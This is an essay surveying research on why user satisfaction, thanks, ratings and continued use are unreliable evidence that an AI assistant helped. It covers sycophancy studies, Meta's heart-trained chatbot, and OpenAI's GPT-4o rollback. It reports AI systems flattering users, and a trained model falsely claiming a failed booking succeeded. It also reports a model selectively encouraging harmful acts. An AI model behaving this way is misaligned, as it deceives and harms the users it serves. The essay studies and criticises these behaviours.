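People who don't know a subject may be bad at recognizing an empty answer. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but don't help anyone understand. In one scenario, an AI system explained Social Security choices to people who knew little about them. Tests of understanding distinguished the two kinds of explanation, but people were satisfied with the placebic ones, and satisfaction was only weakly correlated with test performance. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) likewise reports that the percentage of factually correct sentences is a poor indicator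 of overall satisfaction with a conversation.

### Reading users' reactions

Few users say whether they are pleased. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction in 5,447 conversations, a little under 4 percent, and signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582, about 9 percent.

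Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a very different result after annotating 109 conversations by hand, 34 of them from WildChat. In those 34, they found feedback in 85 of the 86 messages that users sent from the fifth turn onward. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Liu and colleagues count it as negative feedback when a user rephrases a request or asks for something missing, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Praise was rare on either count, so developers who look for thanks learn about only a small minority of their users.

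Software misses much of this feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged did contain some. Newer models presumably do better, but even people disagree about what these messages mean. When two of the researchers classified messages by the kind of feedback they contained, if any, their agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

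Follow-up questions are especially hard to classify. Suppose the woman answers the honest critic with "Which sales did I count twice?" Noddings lists further questions among the signs that a student has received his teacher's care, and the woman may be asking because she has understood the criticism and wants to act on it. But a better answer would have named the sales. Her question fits Liu and colleagues' category of negative feedback for users who ask for missing information. Shi and colleagues list "learning" among nine signs of satisfaction and "insufficient detail" among nine signs of dissatisfaction, so under their scheme she might count as satisfied or dissatisfied. Liu and colleagues also mention a scheme with a separate category for follow-ups, which they don't regard as feedback.

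Shi and colleagues also count compliance and sharing personal details as signs of satisfaction. Noddings would have been wary of both, since she described obedient students who did not feel cared for and a self-centred person who talks freely about himself without noticing that anyone cares.

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats gratitude in a programmer's next message as a sign that the previous reply satisfied her, and reports that manual reviews agreed with a language model's satisfaction scores in over 87 percent of cases. The reviews and scores agree well on how pleased the programmer sounded, but this doesn't show that her code worked.

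Praise can also reward the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues looked at the requests that led to replies users praised. In WildChat, these requests scored higher for quality than others, which may mean that users were praising good answers to hard questions. In a collection from a website where people test models against each other, they scored lower. Many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to break its rules.

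Liu and colleagues also trained small models on replies that a stronger model had rewritten in light of users' complaints. They compared these with models trained on the stronger model's fresh replies to randomly chosen messages. The models trained on rewritten replies mostly did better on a set of short questions but did worse on a harder set.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are very useful but that automatic judges fail to notice their value. They had models revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model resolved the complaint in 89 percent of cases with it and 70 percent without it. When only the revision made with the complaint resolved it, a language model comparing the two revisions preferred that one just 34 percent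 of the time.

This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because revisions were judged on whether they addressed the complaint, which the model was given in only one of the two versions. Human judgements also agreed rather poorly with the automatic verdicts on these real conversations (0.24 on the same scale). The results were cleaner when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers. The larger model fixed these errors 96 percent of the time with feedback and 86 percent without. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so it always simulated a user who knew that something was wrong, unlike the woman with the business plan.

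Don-Yehiya and colleagues left praise out of their experiments. They also discarded about half of the complaints, such as a wish that a pasta recipe had been vegan, because those complaints didn't apply to other users. Still, developers can check a specific complaint such as "You counted the March orders twice", whereas a thank-you, or a heart on a reply from Meta's chatbot, doesn't identify anything that the assistant did well.

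### Satisfied patients

Medicine has a longer record of comparing satisfaction with results. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults in a national survey between 2000 and 2007. The Hospitalist reports that the most satisfied patients had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied, and that their care cost 9 percent more. In a subsample of about 36,000, the most satisfied patients had a 26 percent greater risk of dying during follow-up. Since 3.8 percent of the subsample died, that is a difference of roughly one death per hundred patients.

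Fenton suggested to Medical Economics that satisfied patients may get more unnecessary care, which pleases them but exposes them to risks without improving their health. If so, a doctor who orders a pointless scan because the patient wants one is rather like the assistant that praised the plan.

However, this kind of study can't establish that. Seriously ill people may see their doctors more and come to like them, so illness could explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic disease, health status and previous use of health care. The results for admissions and spending barely changed when they left out people who rated their health as poor or had three or more chronic diseases. According to the Primary Care Collaborative, critics still objected to the adjustments and cited other studies that linked higher satisfaction with better outcomes, including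 fewer deaths in hospital.

A 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues was much more encouraging. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, patients who reported better experiences tended to have better health, by their own ratings and by objective measures. They were also more likely to take their medicines as recommended and to use screening and immunization. Evidence on technical quality and on harm caused by care was more limited. Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* describes 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023, in which the links between patient experience and safety were also positive but not consistent across studies.

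Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers asked. Doyle and colleagues reviewed work on patient experience, meaning what happened from the patient's point of view. A patient can report whether anyone explained a medicine's side effects even if she doesn't know whether it was the right medicine. To say how satisfied she was, she also has to compare her care with what she expected.

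The studies of experience have the same weakness as Fenton's, because they mostly show correlations. A well-run ward may explain medicines carefully and also prevent infections, without either causing the other. But a good experience could also contribute to good care, because patients who feel respected may be more willing to say when something is wrong.

### Students who felt they had learned less

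In 2019 Deslauriers and colleagues studied undergraduates in "active learning" classes, where students work on problems instead of mostly listening to a lecturer. These students learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) discusses this pattern and another, in which fluent instructors make students more interested and more confident that they are learning without improving their performance. Students who work on a problem find out what they don't understand. A smooth lecture can hide this from them, and so might the smooth writing of AI assistants.

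Other classroom studies found similar results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77 percent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in classes with a lot. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to an active or a conventional statistics workshop. Students in the active workshop had more knowledge and confidence but were not more satisfied, though only 39 students answered the questionnaire.

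*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomized trial in which medical students, by contrast, felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. All of them had finished a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. If so, an experienced business owner's satisfaction with a review of her plan should count for more than a beginner's.

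These experiments compare the average student under one method with the average student under another. Within a single class, the students who feel they learned most may well be right, and the experiments don't show otherwise. But a company that uses ratings to choose between two versions of an assistant is comparing methods, and in that kind of comparison the ratings from Deslauriers' students would have misled their teachers.

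### Advice that people preferred

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people approve of advice that makes them behave worse. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or proposed actions 49 percent more often than humans did, on average. One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

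Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticized their actions. Everyone then rated the reply or the model, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise put things right.

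The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
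| Likely to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make up with the other person in a conflict. They also trusted the endorsing model more, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When they wrote to that person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

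One of the experiments also varied tone separately from agreement, giving some people warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral, machine-like ones. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how highly they rated the reply. People were rewarding the endorsement itself, so just making the assistant less warm would probably not solve the problem. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their ratings but didn't protect them from its influence.

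Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from endorsement making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. They also measured only intentions and didn't check whether anyone later apologized. In the live chats, the critical model disapproved of people whose conflicts no forum had judged. Some of those people may have been in the right, and for them, being less willing to apologize could have been reasonable. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem for anyone who trusts the forum's verdict, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

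### Ratings and regret

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that could leave users "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a story about secret surveillance. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships.

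Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings from more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

They then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations got a lower share of thumbs up than average. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, rated their conversations above average.

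The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more worrying. They suggest that waiting until users have acted on the advice won't always correct their judgment of it, since users who still hold the false belief have no reason to change their minds.

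Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation. They saw only single transcripts, so they couldn't count anyone who regretted a message without telling Claude. A conversation with the potential to disempower someone may also have done no harm. A shy man, for example, may be glad he sent the message Claude wrote for him. Anthropic warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical and probably rate the ones that were unusually good or bad.

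People may act on advice that doesn't help them, just as they may give it a thumbs up. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. As Sharma and colleagues note, the experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* mentions, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People seem able to reject advice that sounds wrong while still accepting much that doesn't benefit them.

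### When satisfaction is good evidence

Satisfaction is still useful evidence when the user can check the result herself. The user who asked for a label on the y-axis can look at the new plot and see whether it has one, so if she is pleased, she almost certainly got what she asked for. The same is true if she asks for a shorter translation into her own language, or for a formula that should give a total she already knows. Tronto's car owner can likewise see whether the car is clean.

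People can check some parts of a result and misjudge others. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites a study of experienced software developers who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They could presumably see whether their code ran, but not how long the work would have taken without AI. Their satisfaction would therefore have been better evidence that the code worked than that AI had saved them time.

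If the woman had asked the assistant to put her plan into a table, her thanks would be fairly good evidence that it had. But she asked it to look for mistakes, and she might have thanked it just as warmly if it had missed one as if it had correctly told her there were none.

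## What happens when an assistant is trained to win approval

A company that has collected thanks, heart reactions and thumbs-up ratings can train its assistant to get more of them. This can make even a fairly good signal less reliable, because training reinforces whatever wins approval, and helping people is only one way to win it. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a reliable measure may stop being reliable once people make it a target.

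### Thanks before and after training

A hypothetical assistant helps 60 of every 100 users. Thirty percent of the people it helps say thank you, and so do 20 percent of the rest, out of politeness or because they haven't noticed that the answer was wrong. The assistant therefore gets 18 thank-yous from people it helped and 8 from people it didn't. If the company knows nothing else about a user, it should estimate a 60 percent chance that the assistant helped her. If she says thank you, the chance rises to 18 in 26, or about 69 percent, so her thanks are modest evidence of help.

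The company then trains the assistant to earn more thanks, and the assistant learns a manner that pleases the people it fails to help. They now thank it 35 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, while nothing changes for the people it does help.

| Per 100 users | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| People the assistant helps | 60 | 60 |
| Thanks from people it helps | 18 | 18 |
| Thanks from everyone else | 8 | 14 |
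| All thanks | 26 | 32 |
| Chance that a thankful user got help | 69% | 56% |

The company sees thanks rise by almost a quarter, but the assistant has helped no more users than before. Users who thank it are now less likely to have been helped than users who say nothing. It helped 60 percent of users overall, 56 percent of those who thanked it, and 62 percent of those who said nothing (42 of 68).

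If the company had instead kept the old manner and found a way to help all 100 users, only 30 would have said thank you. An executive who chose between the two versions by counting thanks would pick the one that helps 60 people over the one that helps all 100.

Training on thanks doesn't have to end like this. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of thanks, which went from 30:20 to 30:35. A warmer manner that raised both rates by half would have left the 69 percent unchanged. Thanks become a less reliable signal when pleasing people without helping them is easier than helping them, as is often the case with advice. For example, an assistant can please the woman with the business plan by praising it, which is easier than helping her by finding the double counting.

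### How training enlarges a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes an assistant agree more often with a user's false belief. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a standard idealization of the last step, in which training changes the chance of each possible answer like this:

new chance = old chance × e^(βr) ÷ Z

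Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, β is how strongly training pushes toward high scores, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an assistant agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and a reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and agreement rises to 40 percent. If β is 2, it rises to 65 percent. If corrections score a point higher instead, agreement falls to 8 percent when β is 1. If the assistant never agreed with the belief before training, it won't start, because its odds of agreement are zero and multiplying them still gives zero.

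The average scores don't always determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten is charming and scores 5, the other nine score −1, and every correction scores 0. The average agreeing answer now scores lower than the average correction, and gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with β at 1, the charming answers become so common that agreement reaches 79 percent. A developer who tried a little of this training and liked the result could therefore get the opposite result by doing more.

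Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common. On the other prompts it made sycophancy rarer, so the same training can make an assistant more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

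They attribute the bias toward agreement to the people whose choices trained the reward model, and conjecture that it will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it when she rates her own conversation, while a paid annotator might not hold that belief.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, offer some evidence on this conjecture, though they weren't testing it. They examined three collections of human choices between answers and found that people leaned only slightly toward the more agreeable answer, often when the user was right. In Anthropic's data from crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. The difference was only 1.5 percentage points in Community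 Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

The three collections differed when users made false claims about morals or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own messages, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. That fits the conjecture, but who wrote the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers as if the requests were their own and favoured agreement by only 3 points.

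### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published an unusually full account of training a chatbot on its users' reactions. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions because they were easy to interpret, associated with users coming back and, though rare, numerous enough to learn from. Users gave hearts most in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often as they were leaving the chat.

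The reward model, whose input included up to ten turns of conversation before each reply, was good at predicting hearts. Given one reply that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes lowered the scores of justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

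They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward, learned from paid annotators' choices, and 0.3 to a safety reward. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the procedure moved it toward the highest-scoring one. Finally, Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

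| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first version would receive about 1,000 hearts per million messages, and the third about 1,280. The second version's gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent.

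The third version scores 0.25 lower than the first on helpfulness. By the formula in Lambert's textbook, that gap means annotators would prefer the first version's answer about 56 percent of the time. The loss is real but not large, and the helpfulness score itself only predicts approval, by annotators rather than users.

In the study, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people like to end a pleasant chat on a friendly note. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot trained on its scores began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said "Bye!" over and over. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half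 as often as the first version did.

But the goodbyes can't account for much of the extra approval. Even if a "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, two more such messages in every hundred would raise total hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent increase presumably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

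Some of those users may have been better off, since a cheerful reply can help a person who wants company. Han and colleagues can't tell, because they didn't measure anything in the users' lives. They did recognize the goodbyes as a fault, even though users rewarded them with hearts, and they found the goodbyes partly by reading the replies.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the same kind of trouble on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

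OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, blames too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second account, of 2 May, OpenAI says that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data it had added as a reward is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

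OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Neither account includes a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that feedback caused.

The two accounts are more informative about why nobody stopped the launch. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite their doubts because the users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

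OpenAI could hardly have caught the problem through its trial with users. These trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs ratings had taught the model to flatter, a trial that counted those ratings would show an improvement. In the invented example, the company would likewise see thanks rise from 26 to 32 and conclude that it had succeeded. The expert testers noticed something because they read the answers and had some idea of what a good one would look like.

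Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testers and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it also promised to rely more heavily on users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people soon tire of or regret, but it will miss the woman who never learns that her plan was wrong.

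### Earlier experiments

Researchers had described much of this before either company reported it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

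To find out why assistants are sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. When the researchers selected answers more and more strongly with the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

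*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the study of real people that comes closest to the invented example. Training a model on human approval raised evaluators' approval of its answers to questions by 6 to 9 points and of its programs by 14 points, but barely improved correctness in either case. The evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers as right, which corresponds to the example's jump from 20 to 35 percent among people the assistant didn't help.

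Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for the user with software that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor feedback when told of it. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. A real user might have given a thumbs-up before finding out that there was no ticket.

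In another scenario, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of them would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from how they described themselves and to encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had instructed their simulated users to be easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people reward such behaviour, but it shows that good average results can hide serious harm to a few users.

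### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have known about the problem for years, but they haven't eliminated it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. In each message a user faced a decision, such as how to invest some money, and mentioned which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has not grown or shrunk significantly since 2024.

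Other measurements vary with the model and the kind of sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 somewhat older models both sides of the same quarrels, and in 48 percent of cases the models told each side that it wasn't in the wrong. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from version 2.0 to 2.5 and returned to about its old level in 3.0. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

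Users may give higher ratings to a less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss public policy with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic, and one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was still right 82 percent of the time at the end, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. But people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful.

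Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. In their second study, 198 people each wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the finished emails were about equally good. People rated the more accurate assistant lower, but it didn't measurably help them more with this fairly easy task.

Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery, however. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may already have found roughly the amount of agreement users like best. Training on approval would then tend to keep assistants at that level, whether or not it is best for users.

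That amount of sycophancy doesn't prevent assistants from helping. In the same experiment, talking to the ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot made people's answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. It also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though 82 percent of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted it would drive them apart. The more sycophantic chatbot did not bring people closer together. People apparently discount some of the agreement they expect and use the information that comes with it.

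None of this proves that training on approval made today's models sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy that requires no training. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Is trained approval still reception?

Noddings' objection to demanding a response from the cared-for suggests a similar argument about approval that a company has trained its assistant to get:

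1. What completes care is the cared-for's free response to it.
2. If somebody produces the response with a technique for producing it, it is not a free response to care.
3. Training on approval is such a technique.

The thanks, hearts and thumbs-ups that an assistant wins through such training would therefore not complete care. If a company trained on them because they seemed to show that care had been received, the training would have replaced those signs of reception with something else.

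The second premise is too strong. Nobody forces a user to tap a heart, and many free responses have some technique behind them. A hospital may teach its nurses to sit down when they talk to patients, because patients like it. A patient who relaxes when the nurse sits beside him and listens has still received her care. His response wouldn't count if the technique would have produced it without any care, for instance if he would have relaxed just as much with a nurse who sat down but paid no attention to him.

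With that correction, the argument applies to only some of the approval. (It can be about help here, since nobody knows whether the assistant cares.) In the invented example, 32 users are thankful after training. The assistant helped 18 of them, and they are responding to that help exactly as they did before, so training hasn't taken anything from them. The other 14 include people who are thanking the assistant for its manner. Because the company can't tell the two groups apart, it has made even genuine thanks less reliable as evidence of help.

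### Carers learn from smiles too

Defenders of this kind of training can reply that human carers also learn from the responses they get. Noddings stresses how much teachers depend on their students' responses, physicians on their patients' and parents on their infants'. A mother whose baby smiles when she hums will hum again. In behavioral terms, the smile has reinforced the humming, just as a user's heart reaction reinforces an assistant's cheerful reply.

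Noddings disliked descriptions of behavior as reinforcement. In a passage of *Caring* that Aiken reprints, she calls it "just nonsense" to say that comforting a crying infant will reinforce his crying. She doubts that she could know what was being reinforced without being inside the infant, so she watches him to find out what is wrong, noticing whether he draws up a knee or sucks his fist. Her doubt is also reasonable about the hearts users give an assistant, since Meta meant to reinforce whatever pleased its users and also reinforced saying goodbye.

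Smiles surely do reinforce what mothers do, so a better test is what a mother does when she could get the smile without meeting the need. She may be able to make a hungry baby laugh by tickling him, but she will feed him, because she wanted the smile as a sign that he was content. Training that rewards only smiles favors tickling, because it earns the same reward as feeding and is quicker.

Developers can narrow this difference by rewarding other things too, as both Meta and OpenAI did. They can also refuse to act on approval they have reason to distrust. OpenAI did this belatedly when it withdrew an update that it had launched because trial users liked it. The withdrawal is roughly what the mother does when she stops tickling and warms the milk.

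The mother is also learning about one baby. If he hates humming, she stops, even if other babies enjoy it. Meta combined heart reactions from many people in one reward model and used it to shape replies to everyone, so the reactions of people who were leaving affected how the chatbot answered someone who had just arrived.

This can go wrong even if the assistant doesn't want anything. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that human flatterers pursue their own goals, whereas an AI system's flattery emerges from its training data and what its developers optimized. They add that human flattery often has witnesses, who may laugh at it. A conversation with an assistant usually has no witnesses, so the user loses a check that might have made her suspicious.

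These differences don't neatly separate humans from machines. A hotel chain that trains its receptionists to do whatever raises review scores is doing something very like Meta's experiment, and a teacher whose pay depended on her pupils' smiles would be under pressure to make them smile whether or not they were learning.

An assistant trained only on approval may be less like the mother than like Barbara, the girl in Holt's classroom who watched her teacher's face. This worked for Barbara because the teacher knew the answer. The woman with the business plan doesn't know about the double counting, so an assistant wouldn't find it by watching her reactions.

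## Continued use and dependence as false signs of care

Suppose the woman with the business plan comes back to the assistant the next day and most days after that. Most developers would take this as a better sign than her thanks. Thanking the assistant took no effort, but coming back takes time and perhaps a monthly fee, and she could have gone elsewhere. Meta chose to train on hearts partly because users who gave them tended to return.

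### The good doctor and the only doctor

People go back to a doctor who has helped them. By the second visit a patient knows how the first treatment turned out, so her return reflects the result, which her thanks on the first day could not. Someone who discovers that an adviser's praise cost her money will probably look for another adviser. Coming back also resembles the responses Noddings looks for in the cared-for. A student who brings his teacher another question has responded to her, even if he never says thank you.

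But people also go back when they have no alternative, as with the only doctor in town. The old man lets his neighbour do the shopping week after week because he believes nobody else would. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) discusses research on why people stay with online services, and one reason is that they would lose the data they have put in if they left. An assistant that remembers a year of the woman's sales figures could keep her for the same reason, even if its advice were mediocre. She will leave over bad advice only if she notices it, and she may never learn about the double counting.

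If, as Noddings' account suggests, people who have received care get on with their own projects, good care may lower use. A pupil who has learned fractions stops asking about them. If the assistant had taught the woman to check that each sale appears only once, she might not open the assistant again until she wrote next year's plan. Meta's measure of retention would count her as a lost user, along with everyone who left because they were dissatisfied.

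Falling use can be a sign of good care only when people stop because they have outgrown the need for help. Some needs can't be outgrown. Kittay's daughter Sesha will always need help, and it would be absurd to judge her carers less favorably for that.

### Reliance, habit and dependence

People who open an assistant every day may have very different reasons.

- A carpenter relies on one by choice. It writes his invoices so that he can spend the evening with his children. He checks the totals, knows what he has handed over, and would switch if he found something better.
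- A commuter uses one out of habit. She asks it for a quiz question every morning because she did so yesterday. When the service is down she looks out of the train window and hardly misses it.
- A man depends on one to deal with his sister. He can no longer answer her messages without asking it what she means. He is anxious when it is unavailable and trusts his own judgement less than he used to, and he keeps asking although the answers no longer settle him.

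All three have perfect retention, and the carpenter may well use his assistant the most. They differ in why they return, what happens when they can't, and how using the assistant affects the rest of their lives.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often discover emotional support from AI during routine use, find it better than they expected, and then turn to other people less. People can also become dependent without using a companion app. Very few of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used chatbots for companionship, but some were dependent on them. The dependent participants were more excited about chatbots and their benefits than the others.

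A user can thank an AI and still be dependent on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who kept bringing her worries and relationship difficulties to AI companions. She treated one companion's advice about her mother as reliable, asked whether she should go on living as she had been, and thanked the companion by name.

### Whether use leads to more use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with conversations about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything at all. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged almost 28.

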